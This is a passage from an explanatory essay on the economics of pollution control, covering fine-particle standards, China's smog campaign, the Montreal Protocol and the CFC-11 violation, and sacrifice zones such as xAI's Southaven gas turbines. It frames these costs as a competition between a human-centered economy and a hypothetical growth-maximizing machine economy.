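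In 2024 EPA lowered the annual limit for fine particles (less than 2.5 micrometers across) from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic meter of air. It expected the new limit to prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032 and to bring as much as $77 in health benefits for each dollar spent. Under the Trump administration, EPA asked a federal appeals court to strike the limit down. On June 26, 2026, the court refused, which left the limit in force, and repeated that EPA may not weigh costs when it sets such limits. In July another federal court gave EPA until February 6, 2027, to identify the areas that violate the new limit, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026).

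In late 2026 the stricter limit is still law, but states don't yet have to produce plans for the areas that exceed it. Vargas points out that EPA could also try to repeal the limit through a new rulemaking. No longer assigning a value to health benefits will probably matter most for technology rules, where regulators can weigh costs and leaving out a benefit can change the decision.

### Lost productivity, growth and jobs

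Besides adding equipment and fuel costs, strict air rules may cause a factory to produce less with the same workers and machines, and some factories may close or never open. Economists can study these effects fairly easily because counties whose air pollution exceeds a limit get stricter rules than other counties, so similar factories can be compared under each set of rules.

In *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, Michael Greenstone, John List and Chad Syverson (2012) studied nearly 1.2 million yearly records of individual plants from 1972 to 1993. They measured total factor productivity, which is how much a plant produces from a given amount of labor, machinery and materials. Stricter rules lowered it by 2.6 percent at polluting plants that stayed open. Correcting for plants that closed and for higher prices, which can hide a fall in physical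 output, raised the estimated loss to 4.8 percent. This came to about $21 billion a year in 2010 dollars, or 8.8 percent of manufacturers' profits. That is a serious burden for the industries concerned, although it is only about 0.3 percent of national output. The productivity loss also overlaps with the spending in the surveys, since the money and labor used to run a scrubber show up as lower productivity.

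In an earlier study of the same kind, Greenstone (2002) found that counties under strict rules lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries over fifteen years, compared with other counties. The national loss was smaller, because when a company closes a plant in a strict county and opens one in a lenient county, the comparison adds the jobs gained in the second county to the jobs lost in the first. This offers little reassurance to a human-centered owner, because production that it drives away may go to a growth maximizer.

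Workers bore much of the cost. Reed Walker (2013) used linked records of workers and firms to follow people whose industries came under stricter rules after 1990. Over the following years, the average worker lost a total of about 20 percent of one year's pay, and nearly all of the loss fell on people who left their employers. The losses added up to about $5.4 billion, which is small compared with the law's estimated benefits, but they were large for the workers who had to find new jobs.

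Comparisons between counties can't show whether regulation slows the whole economy. To estimate that effect, economists model all industries with and without the cost of pollution controls. Dale Jorgenson and Peter Wilcoxen (1990) found that pollution rules of every kind had lowered American growth by about 0.19 percentage points a year from 1973 to 1985, and would leave output about 2.6 percent lower in the long run. EPA used their model for the Clean Air Act alone and found that output in 1990 was about 1 percent lower than it would have been without the Act.

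The effect of these estimates on a long competition depends on whether the slowdown lasts. A loss of 0.19 points was between 6 and 7 percent of growth in those years. If it lasted forever, a human-centered owner would have about 64 percent of its rival's size after ten doublings. But in the model, growth slows only while the economy adjusts to the new costs, then returns to about its old rate from a slightly lower level, so most of the loss happens once. The ongoing cost of clean air is closer to the 1 percent of output spent on controls, which would leave the owner with 93 percent of its rival's size after ten doublings.

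The early models also left out the effect of clean air on workers. When Jorgenson and other colleagues later included it, they found that the Act had raised output in 2010 by up to 1.5 percent, according to the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group that supports the law. EPA projected that healthier workers and lower medical bills would more than pay for the 1990 amendments. If so, even an owner who cares only about output should want clean air as long as people do the work. If machines do the work instead, that owner still bears the cost of clean air but gains no output from it.

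### China's campaign against smog

The United States cleaned its air over half a century while its economy grew about 3 percent a year. China did much of the same work in a few years while growing about 7 percent a year. In September 2013, after a winter of severe smog in Beijing, the Chinese government issued a plan that required fine particle levels to fall by 2017. The required cuts were 25 percent in the region around Beijing, 20 percent around Shanghai and 15 percent in the Pearl River Delta. Officials tightened standards for power plants and heavy industry, shut old factories, upgraded or closed coal boilers, and moved households from coal to gas and electricity.

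Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Drivers of improved PM2.5 air quality in China from 2013 to 2017* that the average person's exposure to fine particles fell from 61.8 to 42.0 micrograms per cubic meter, a drop of 32 percent. Using models of weather and atmospheric chemistry, they found that weather explained only a small part of the drop. Stricter standards for industry were among the most effective measures. The Chinese economy grew by about 30 percent over the same period.

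Before the campaign began, a government research institute estimated that it would require 1.7 trillion yuan of investment over five years. That is about 0.5 percent of China's output in those years, close to the American figures. The estimate excludes the lost output of closed factories and the hardship that haste caused. In the winter of 2017, some families and schools in northern China had lost their coal stoves before the gas supply was ready.

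China's experience is good evidence that a fast-growing economy can afford the first large cuts. It is weaker evidence about deep cuts, since the air that Chinese people breathed in 2017 still had more than four times as many fine particles as the current American limit allows. It also suggests that a country can delay some protection until after decades of dirty growth, because soot washes out of the air within days or weeks once the chimneys stop. But people die in the meantime, and a human-centered owner would presumably not want to accept those deaths.

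### Why the last percentages cost most

All of these figures come from economies that grew a few-fold while they were cleaning up. A machine economy might grow a hundredfold or a thousandfold, and would have to clean up more as it grew. If output grows G-fold and production methods stay the same, pollution without controls also grows G-fold. To keep pollution at its original level, the owner can let only 1/G of it escape and has to remove the remaining share, 1 − 1/G. For the American economy, which has grown 4.5-fold since 1970, that share is 78 percent. Americans removed about 95 percent, which is why their air improved. The required share rises to 99 percent at 100-fold growth and 99.9 percent at 1,000-fold growth.

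Raising the share of pollution removed from 99 to 99.9 percent is usually expensive. If a chimney emits 100 tons of soot and a $1,000 filter catches 90 percent of whatever reaches it, the first filter catches 90 tons, at about $11 a ton. A second one behind it has to handle just as much gas but catches only 9 tons, at about $111 a ton. A third catches 0.9 tons, at more than $1,100 a ton. The cost per ton also rises because companies start with the cheapest cuts, and what is left comes increasingly from leaks, brief breakdowns and small, scattered sources that have no chimney to put a filter on.

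The total cost of controlling pollution grows much more slowly than the cost of removing the last ton. Each additional set of filters allows ten times as much output for the same total pollution. If one set costs 0.4 percent of output, in line with the American experience, the share of output spent on filters rises as follows.

| Growth in output | Share of pollution to remove | Filters in a row | Cost as a share of output |
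|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 90% | 1 | 0.4% |
| 100-fold | 99% | 2 | 0.8% |
| 1,000-fold | 99.9% | 3 | 1.2% |

The cost of filters grows slightly faster than the economy, so its share of output slowly rises. The harm to competitiveness is still modest. An owner whose filter costs rose steadily from nothing to 1.2 percent of output during thousandfold growth (about ten doublings) would end up at about 96 percent of its rival's size. If the filters cost ten times as much, the figure would be 66 percent. Real filters may well do worse than the ones in the table, since soot that gets through the first filter is often the hardest to catch.

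The calculation assumes that methods stay the same, but the largest American emission cuts came from changing them. The best example is lead. EPA estimated that without the law, the country would have emitted 237,000 tons of it in 1990, but actual emissions were only about 3,000 tons. Refiners achieved this by taking the lead out of gasoline, so cars didn't need better filters to capture it.

Sulfur has a similar history. Curtis Carlson and colleagues (2000), in *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities*, estimated that emissions trading could save $700 million to $800 million a year compared with a uniform standard. But they found that much of the fall in the cost of removing sulfur had come from better technology and from low-sulfur coal, which had become cheaper to ship east by rail. Many power companies later replaced coal with natural gas, which contains almost no sulfur, and wind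 turbines and solar panels need no fuel. Owners that switch avoid the high cost of removing the last few percent of sulfur from coal emissions.

If the clean method is also the cheapest, a growth maximizer will adopt it too, and clean air will no longer put a human-centered economy at a disadvantage. A machine economy that ran on solar power would avoid most of the smoke that the Clean Air Act was written to control. It would still have to mine, smelt and build, which raises dust that is hard to catch. The EPA reports that U.S. concentrations of PM10, a measure that includes coarser dust, have risen by 23 percent since 2010, while most other common pollutants have declined. New methods can also introduce new pollutants. After refiners stopped adding lead to gasoline, they used a chemical called MTBE to help it burn well, and MTBE leaked from storage tanks into drinking water.

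Soot and sulfur do most of their damage within a few hundred miles, so a country can improve its own air even if distant rivals do nothing. But pollutants that last for decades and spread around the planet stay dangerous unless nearly every country stops emitting them.

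## The ozone layer: a worldwide ban and how a violation was caught

For much of the twentieth century, people used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon, to cool refrigerators, propel sprays and fill insulating foam with gas. CFCs spread around the planet and destroyed part of the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet radiation. Governments eventually agreed to stop production everywhere. The ban cost little, and almost everyone obeyed it. It is probably the most encouraging precedent for a human-centered owner, but in 1987 every large producer was a country whose people needed the ozone layer.

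### How CFCs destroy ozone

Near the ground, CFCs hardly react with anything. They don't burn or dissolve in rain, so they last for decades, long enough for air currents to carry them into the stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 kilometers up. Strong ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom (Cl) takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), and the resulting chlorine monoxide (ClO) then gives it up to a free oxygen atom:

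Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged, so it may destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction binds it. The loss is worst over Antarctica in spring. The US ocean and weather agency, NOAA (2026), explains that a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps air cold enough for clouds to form, and that cloud particles help chlorine destroy ozone. British scientists reported the resulting "ozone hole" in 1985.

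The ozone layer absorbs about 90 percent of harmful ultraviolet radiation, according to the review *The impact of climate change on skin cancer incidence*. The rest damages DNA, and increased exposure causes more skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage, as IT-Online reported from NASA and NOAA findings. Ultraviolet light harms machines much less. It cracks plastic and fades paint, but a metal case or a coating blocks it, and satellites work above the ozone layer, without its protection. Electronics makers also contributed to ozone loss by using a CFC to clean circuit boards.

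### The Montreal Protocol

In September 1987, two dozen countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It required rich countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve it by 1998. As evidence of damage grew and substitutes appeared, the members agreed in 1990 to end production by 2000, and in 1992 to end it by 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010.

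The treaty also made it costly to stay out. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members and later could not sell CFCs to them. The trade limits also extended to products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. As more countries joined, the market left for the others shrank. Eventually every country ratified the treaty.

Poorer countries joined partly because rich ones paid. Since 1991 the Multilateral Fund has covered the extra cost of converting their factories. At a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $360 million in new money, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat. The secretariat says 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out so far.

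### What the substitutes cost

The ban cost less than forecast. In *Polluted Data* (1997), the economists Eban Goodstein and Hart Hodges reported that in 1988, halving CFC use within ten years was expected to cost $3.55 per kilogram. By 1993 the goal was a complete ban by 1996, yet the estimate had fallen to $2.45. Some users saved money. The telecommunications company Nortel spent about $1 million on new ways of cleaning circuit boards and saved about $4 million on solvent and waste disposal.

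The ban made asthma inhalers more expensive for American patients, who had to switch from cheap generic drugs to patented ones when CFC inhalers left the market at the end of 2008. Their average payment per prescription rose from about $14 to $25. Many of the new refrigerants are hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. The treaty's members agreed in 2016 to phase those down too, and world production peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

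A study for the Canadian government, *Global Benefits and Costs of the Montreal Protocol* (1997), estimated the protocol's worldwide cost from 1987 to 2060 at $235 billion, or about 0.75 percent of one year's world output at the time. The United States was spending about half that share on clean air every year. Most of the money went to redesigning products and rebuilding factories. A refrigerator maker has to redesign its compressor only once, however many refrigerators it later sells, so the expense is like a fixed cost.

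The Canadian study valued the treaty's benefits, excluding health effects, at $459 billion: $238 billion for fisheries, $191 billion for farming and $30 billion for longer-lasting materials. A growth maximizer would value only the materials benefit, which was about an eighth of the treaty's cost. Left to itself, it would have kept using CFCs wherever they were cheaper.

### The world without a ban

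In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009), the NASA scientist Paul Newman and colleagues simulated an atmosphere in which CFC production kept growing by 3 percent a year. By 2020 the simulated world had lost 17 percent of its ozone compared with 1980, and by 2065 it had lost 67 percent. The Antarctic hole became permanent, and in the 2050s ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics collapsed. By 2060 the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in northern mid-latitude summers.

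Arjan van Dijk and colleagues (2013) combined similar simulations with a model of cancer risk and estimated that by 2030 the treaty will prevent about 2 million cases of skin cancer a year. The EPA estimated that it will spare Americans born between 1890 and 2100 about 443 million cases and 2.3 million deaths. These estimates assume that without the treaty people would have spent just as much time in the sun. They would surely have covered up or stayed indoors, which would have reduced the number of cancers, but having to do so is itself a loss of habitability.

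Unlike people, crops and forests can't cover up against ultraviolet radiation. Paul Young and colleagues (2021) estimated that without the treaty, plants and soils would hold 325 billion to 690 billion tons less carbon by the end of this century, because ultraviolet damage would slow plant growth. The effect on plants is the least certain part of the calculation, since it is extrapolated from experiments with much smaller increases in radiation. Even so, ozone loss would more plausibly threaten human survival by reducing the food supply than by causing skin cancer.

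### The CFC-11 violation

CFC-11, which manufacturers used mainly in insulating foam, still supplies about a quarter of the chlorine that reaches the stratosphere. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, so emissions should have come only from old foam, which leaks a little less each year. But Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the gas's atmospheric concentration fell only about half as fast after 2012 as before. They calculated that emissions averaged 54,000 metric tons a year from 2002 to 2012 and 67,000 from 2014 to 2016, an increase of 13,000 tons a year, give or take 5,000.

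A change in the winds that carry CFC-11 up to the stratosphere, where sunlight destroys it, could also have slowed the decline. Simulations suggested that it might explain up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had grown by 50 percent, which suggested new emissions in the north, since gas takes about a year to mix across the equator. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall with other industrial gases that reach the island from eastern Asia. Old foam was an unlikely source, because the fraction of its CFC-11 leaking each year would have had to double in 15 years. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

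Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, went to China that year and found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 among foam makers, according to the group's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. They could not tell how much of the global rise came from those firms.

Two island stations supplied much of the evidence about where the CFC-11 was coming from. Gosan, on South Korea's Jeju Island, lies about 500 kilometers northeast of Shanghai, and Hateruma is a small Japanese island east of Taiwan. Both take readings often enough to record a spike whenever polluted air passes, and the CFC-11 spikes had grown since 2013. Scientists used weather records to trace the path of the air in each reading. If readings jump when the air has crossed one province but not when it has crossed another, the first province is the likely source.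 Scientists used computer models to do this for the whole region at once, looking for the map of emissions that best reproduced the measurements.

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 (±3,000) tons more CFC-11 a year in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012. Most of the increase came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. Eastern China's increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise, and nobody has located the source of the rest.

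China promised a crackdown. In 2021 scientists reported that global CFC-11 emissions had fallen by 18,000 tons between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tons, according to NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*. Emissions from eastern China had dropped to about 5,000 tons, lower than before the violation. In an account by the research institute CIRES, Montzka said the treaty "appears to have passed" the test. But exposure may not explain the whole drop. Emissions of related chemicals had started to fall a year or two before those of CFC-11, so illegal production was probably declining in 2017 and 2018, partly before the first report came out.

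The violation did little damage. The extra 13,000 tons a year for six years added up to 78,000 tons, less than three months of emissions at the late-1980s peak of about 350,000 tons a year. But foam made with the illegal gas will keep leaking, and eastern China may hold as much as 112,000 tons more CFC-11 than it did before 2013. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* (Dhomse et al., 2019) estimated that if foam makers had taken another ten years to stop, the ozone layer would have recovered about two years later.

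### Why the defense was cheap

In the 1980s a small number of chemical companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Governments could therefore regulate a few dozen factories instead of hundreds of millions of refrigerator owners, and the same companies could profit by selling the substitutes. Governments would no longer have so few factories to regulate if automation made small chemical plants cheap enough to build anywhere.

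Good substitutes for CFCs would still exist in a machine economy, and a growth maximizer would use them wherever they were cheaper or better. But it would go back to CFCs to save even a small amount of money. Something similar may have happened in China, where supplies of an earlier substitute for CFC-11 became restricted in 2013. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced ‘mystery emissions’ of CFCs back to eastern China* suggests that some foam makers may not have wanted to switch to the next substitute.

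CFC-11 is also unusually easy to detect. It has no natural source and lasts for about half a century, so a new leak can be detected even from a remote mountain. South Korea and Japan could measure China's emissions without its permission, and this would also be possible if the producer were hostile. Finding the source is harder. The scientists write that the stations would have missed the factories if they had been a few hundred kilometers farther west or south, or in India, Russia or most of Africa.

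Monitoring coverage may be getting worse. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reported a warning from the World Meteorological Organization that the world is losing its ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery. At the Kigali meeting, members discussed new stations in poorly covered regions but could not agree on how host countries would run them. They also could not agree on measures against illegal trade.

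Detection also has to be fast relative to the growth of the economy it monitors. Scientists took about six years to notice the CFC-11 increase and publish their findings, but the delay did little harm because emissions stayed roughly level. In an economy that doubled every year, a leak of 13,000 tons that grew at the same rate would reach 832,000 tons after six years, more than twice the late-1980s peak. Monitoring good enough for today's chemical industry could therefore be far too slow for a rapidly growing machine economy.

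The great powers' willingness to act mattered most. Before the United States ratified the treaty, the EPA estimated that it would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits worth $3,575 billion, mostly from avoided deaths. Even if the United States had acted alone, the benefits would have been $1,373 billion, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). China, too, had reason to act against its own foam makers, since its people need the ozone layer and its exporters need foreign customers. A growth maximizer has no such reason, and a trade ban wouldn't hurt it if it could make everything it needed.

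A producer like that could also threaten to damage the ozone layer. In the late 1980s the world used about a million tons of CFCs a year, at one or two dollars per kilogram, so one or two billion dollars a year was enough to cause global harm. Nobody can filter the gas back out of the stratosphere, so the attacker has the advantage once the gas is emitted. The defender's main advantage is time, because serious damage takes decades of emissions. That may be long enough for the human side to stop the producer by force, if it is still strong enough.

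### The ozone layer in 2026

The size of the ozone hole varies a lot with the weather. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 25 million square kilometers. NOAA attributes the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong polar vortex. Newman estimates that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air had contained as much ozone-destroying gas as it did in 2000.

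If current policies continue, ozone should return to 1980 levels around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates come from a 2022 scientific assessment cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full version of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026.

Projections of the ozone layer's recovery may prove optimistic. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent would leak and that production would shrink. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that the leaks are much more serious. Together with debris from space, the leaks could delay recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

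Rockets and satellites are a newer concern. Eos reported in 2026 that solid-fuel rockets damage ozone more than other types do. Satellites leave metal behind when they burn up in the atmosphere. José Ferreira and colleagues (2024) estimated that a typical 250-kilogram satellite produces about 30 kilograms of aluminum oxide particles, which can help chlorine destroy ozone without being used up. They put the total at 17 tons in 2022 and expect more than 360 tons a year once companies have launched the large satellite networks they plan. How much ozone this would destroy is still uncertain.

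Satellite pollution lacks some features that made CFCs easy to ban. The Montreal Protocol doesn't cover it, and aluminum is hard to replace in spacecraft, although Japanese researchers have tried wood. Without a substitute, the pollution would grow with the number of satellites, and the cost of avoiding it could grow in proportion. The particles may take up to 30 years to sink to the ozone layer, so decades' worth could already be sinking by the time anyone measured serious damage.

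## Sacrifice zones: who lives with the pollution

A sacrifice zone is a place whose residents bear severe pollution from activity that benefits people elsewhere. Smoke and poisonous dust do most of their harm near the source, so the people who profit from a factory can avoid most of it by living somewhere else. Ozone loss, by contrast, endangers everyone, including the shareholders of the companies that cause it.

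The phrase "sacrifice zone" comes from American arguments about coal. In a 1974 study, the National Academy of Sciences warned that strip-mined land in the driest parts of the West might never recover, and suggested that the government could declare it a "national sacrifice area". Ranchers and Native Americans who lived there took up the phrase in protest. Activists later applied it to land contaminated by nuclear weapons programs, and then to neighborhoods beside refineries and chemical plants.

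In 2022 David Boyd, then the UN special rapporteur on human rights and the environment, reported to the Human Rights Council that sacrifice zones exist in both rich and poor countries, and that poor and marginalized people bear most of the burden. He called the zones a "stain upon the collective conscience of humanity". Boyd also cited an estimate that pollution and toxic substances kill at least 9 million people a year, more than 90 percent of them in low- and middle-income countries. Most of those deaths come from ordinary air pollution, so the figure is not a death toll for sacrifice zones.

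### Gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX and called SpaceXAI, trains the chatbot Grok at data centers in Memphis, Tennessee. The grid could not supply enough electricity as soon as xAI wanted it, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers, first at its Colossus 1 data center near Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood in southwest Memphis. Campaigners counted as many as 35 turbines there in the spring of 2025, when none had an air permit. That July the county health department issued a permit for 15.

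xAI put the turbines for its second data center, Colossus 2, just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. It installed 27 of them, with a total capacity of 495 megawatts, between August and December 2025, according to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), which the civil rights organization filed in federal court that April. In July 2026, Reuters found emails between the state regulator and xAI's consultants that mentioned 59 turbines, about twice as many as xAI had acknowledged, according to Pakistan Today's *xAI turbines near Black communities face permit scrutiny* (2026). State regulators soon counted 69. Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, puts their capacity at about 1,775 megawatts, enough for more than 1.4 million homes.

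Under the Clean Air Act, a company needs a permit before it builds a plant that could emit 250 tons a year of a major pollutant, and it has to install the best available controls. Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI in July 2025 that the turbines were exempt because they were mobile (each sat on a trailer) and temporary (each would stay for less than 12 months). In January 2026 the EPA said that temporary turbines above the emission thresholds do need permits. *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026) confirmed with thermal images from a drone that the turbines kept running.

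The pollution figures for Southaven are estimates of what the turbines could emit. The NAACP estimates that the first 27 could release about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year, along with 180 tons of fine particles, 580 tons of carbon monoxide and 19 tons of formaldehyde, a carcinogen. Reuters used manufacturers' data for 30 turbines, assumed that they ran all year at 80 percent of capacity, and calculated nearly 2,500 tons of nitrogen oxides, 22 tons of formaldehyde and 4,000 tons of carbon monoxide. The sevenfold gap for carbon monoxide shows how much such estimates depend on their assumptions. But both estimates for nitrogen oxides are more than six times the permit threshold, and a researcher told Reuters that its figure would put the site among the 25 gas plants in the country that emit the most nitrogen oxides.

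The few pollution measurements from Memphis don't agree. Chow (2025), in *We Are the Last of the Forgotten*, tied Colossus 1 to surges of pollution in a historically Black part of the city. University of Tennessee researchers used satellite data and found that peak nitrogen dioxide levels around the site had risen by 79 percent, though peaks are weaker evidence of lasting harm than averages. Air tests that the city commissioned in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but they left out ozone, the pollutant that already exceeded the federal limit in the area.

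The Southaven plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by Earthjustice, one of the legal groups representing the NAACP. About 39 percent of Southaven's residents are Black. On the Tennessee side, about 94 percent of residents within five miles are Black, according to *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026). One neighbor, Taylor Logsdon, bought her house for $79,000 about eleven years ago and pays a mortgage of about $500 a month. Her husband earns $21 an hour as a landscaper. She told Gaffney she doesn't believe they could afford to move, and her children say the noise keeps them awake.

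### The lawsuit and the company's defense

The NAACP asked the court to stop the turbines until xAI had permits, order pollution controls, and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. xAI replied that it had relied on the state's exemption and that lawsuits by citizen groups under the Clean Air Act are unconstitutional. According to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026), it also argued that states have primary responsibility for carrying out federal air standards.

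In June the US Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. It argued that shutting off the turbines could harm national security because the military uses Grok, including in operations against Iran. It also claimed that nobody else could sue once Mississippi had decided that no permit was necessary (E&E News, *Trump DOJ wants to sideline citizens in pollution fights*). If courts accepted that argument, a state regulator sympathetic to a company could remove the neighbors' protection by deciding that the company needed no permit.

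The court rejected the government's request on October 19, 2026. On October 30, Judge Debra Brown also refused to dismiss the case and ruled that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but found that this view did not bind the court. The regulator responded that it isn't a party to the case and isn't bound by the order (Rozier, 2026, *SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines*).

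The plaintiffs have won every important ruling so far, but the case is still open and xAI has paid no penalty in it. In July, xAI agreed with the state to remove all 69 temporary turbines by 2027, as a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant starts up (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). The state's permit board reaffirmed its approval of 41 permanent turbines after a hearing on November 9 and 10 (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). Other residents have filed a proposed class action over noise and lost home values. xAI and SpaceX reply that its claims rest on "flawed legal theories" (Law360, *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*).

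### Why xAI didn't wait

xAI equipped 14 of the first 27 turbines with selective catalytic reduction, which cleans the exhaust by using a catalyst to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. But these are the small turbines, and they account for 182 of the 495 megawatts. The other 13 rely on water injection, which cools the flame so that less nitrogen oxide forms.

Delay was probably the larger expense, since a full permit review can take years. The energy-data firm Cleanview estimates that an AI data center can earn $10 million to $12 million in revenue a year for each megawatt, so delaying 495 megawatts by a year would cost $5 billion to $6 billion in revenue. xAI's profit may be far lower than its revenue, or negative.

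The harm to health looks small beside it. If each ton of fine particles did $150,000 of damage and each ton of nitrogen oxides $10,000, roughly in line with the values EPA has used for power plants, the first 27 turbines would do about $44 million of damage a year. Holding back only the 313 megawatts without catalysts for one month, perhaps long enough to fit catalysts to some of the turbines, would cost at least $260 million in revenue. By these estimates, the neighbors could not have paid xAI to wait even if they had been as rich as the average American.

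In Southaven, the catalysts themselves would therefore cost proportionally little, but waiting months for them is expensive, which tempts a company to start first and clean up afterward.

The penalties are too small to deter violations. Cleanview estimates that 1,775 megawatts would earn $49 million to $58 million a day, so a fine of $124,426 a day would take about a quarter of one percent of that. If the court counted each of the 69 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum fine would be $8.6 million a day, enough to matter to a company. xAI has also told investors that it may have to pay up to $6.1 million for starting construction without water permits on the site of its planned $20 billion data center.

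### Louisiana and Norilsk

About 150 refineries and chemical plants line the Mississippi River between Baton Rouge and New Orleans, many of them next to towns that freed slaves founded. The EPA estimated that the lifetime cancer risk from toxic air in one part of Reserve was about 1,500 in a million, nearly 50 times the national average. The main cause was chloroprene from a synthetic rubber plant that the Japanese company Denka had bought from DuPont.

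Industry groups point out that the state's cancer registry doesn't show unusually high rates across the corridor, but this is weak reassurance for Reserve because no registry could detect the extra cancers expected there. In a neighborhood of 3,000 people, a risk of 1,500 in a million would mean four or five extra cancers over a lifetime, against more than a thousand from other causes. In a statewide study, Kimberly Terrell and Gianna St. Julien of Tulane University (2022) found higher cancer rates in poor areas with more toxic air, and estimated that the pollution causes about 85 extra cases a year.

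Norilsk, in Arctic Siberia, began as a prison camp beside one of the world's richest nickel deposits, and Russia still restricts who may visit. Around 2020, its smelters released about 1.8 million tons of sulfur dioxide a year, roughly as much as the United States. The Blacksmith Institute, an environmental group, reported in 2007 that children living near the copper plant got ear, nose and throat diseases twice as often as children in more distant districts. Journalists often write that workers there die ten years earlier than other Russians, but the origin of that figure is unclear.

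Voting has done little for the residents of Reserve, who are a small minority in a state where the chemical industry provides jobs and tax revenue. For most of Norilsk's history, its residents had no free press or competitive elections. American voters may be becoming less tolerant. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reports that they rejected data center projects in many places in November 2026, the week after Musk announced the two new Southaven data centers.

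Legal pressure helped in Louisiana, but it depended on who held office. Denka agreed with the state in 2017 to cut its chloroprene emissions by about 85 percent. EPA sued for further cuts in 2023 and issued a stricter rule in 2024, but the Trump administration dropped the lawsuit in March 2025. Two months later Denka suspended production, citing weak demand and the cost of pollution controls. In Norilsk, the mining company closed its oldest nickel smelter, which was inside the city, in 2016 but kept running larger smelters nearby. It began capturing sulfur at one of them only in 2023, after years of government pressure and at a cost of billions of dollars.

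Needing workers gives an employer only a limited incentive to protect their health. In Norilsk, the need for labor led less to health protection than to high wages and early pensions, which attracted replacements from the rest of the country. An employer needs people healthy enough to work for some years, but has no comparable need for healthy children or pensioners. The incentive is even weaker along the Mississippi, where many plant workers commute from elsewhere, and a data center with few employees has almost none.

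### The Summers memo

In December 1991 Lawrence Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, signed an internal memo on whether the bank should encourage dirty industries to move to poor countries. His colleague Lant Pritchett had drafted it. After the memo leaked, Summers said the passage was ironic and meant to provoke discussion. The memo's reasoning is still worth taking seriously because it describes what markets tend to do when nobody intervenes.

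The memo made three points. First, economists measure much of the cost of illness by lost earnings, so that cost is lowest where wages are lowest. Second, pollution does more harm per ton as it accumulates, so the first tons in a clean country do little harm. Third, people want clean air more as they grow richer. For example, a slight risk of a cancer that strikes in old age matters more in a country where most people live to be old.

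Suppose the residents of a rich town would pay $10 million to be rid of a smelter, and those of a poor town would accept it for $1 million. If the rich town pays the poor town $5 million to take it, both prefer the result. Economists would call the move efficient even if the rich town paid nothing, because the winners *could* compensate the losers and still be better off.

The most important objection in practice is that the people harmed seldom receive the money. A government or landowner can take the payment while other people breathe the smoke. Those people may not know what is in it, and children can't consent at all. José Lutzenberger, Brazil's environment secretary, wrote to Summers that his reasoning was "perfectly logical but totally insane".

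A deeper objection applies even when the money arrives. The poor town accepts $1 million because its people are poor, but their lungs are as easy to damage as anyone's. Under a rule that sends pollution to the lowest bidder, poverty becomes a reason to expose people to more harm. Defenders can fairly answer that forbidding the deal leaves the town poor and takes away an option. That answer is reasonable for a noisy factory that pays good wages, but much less convincing for lead or chloroprene, when the people who fall ill may never have had a say.

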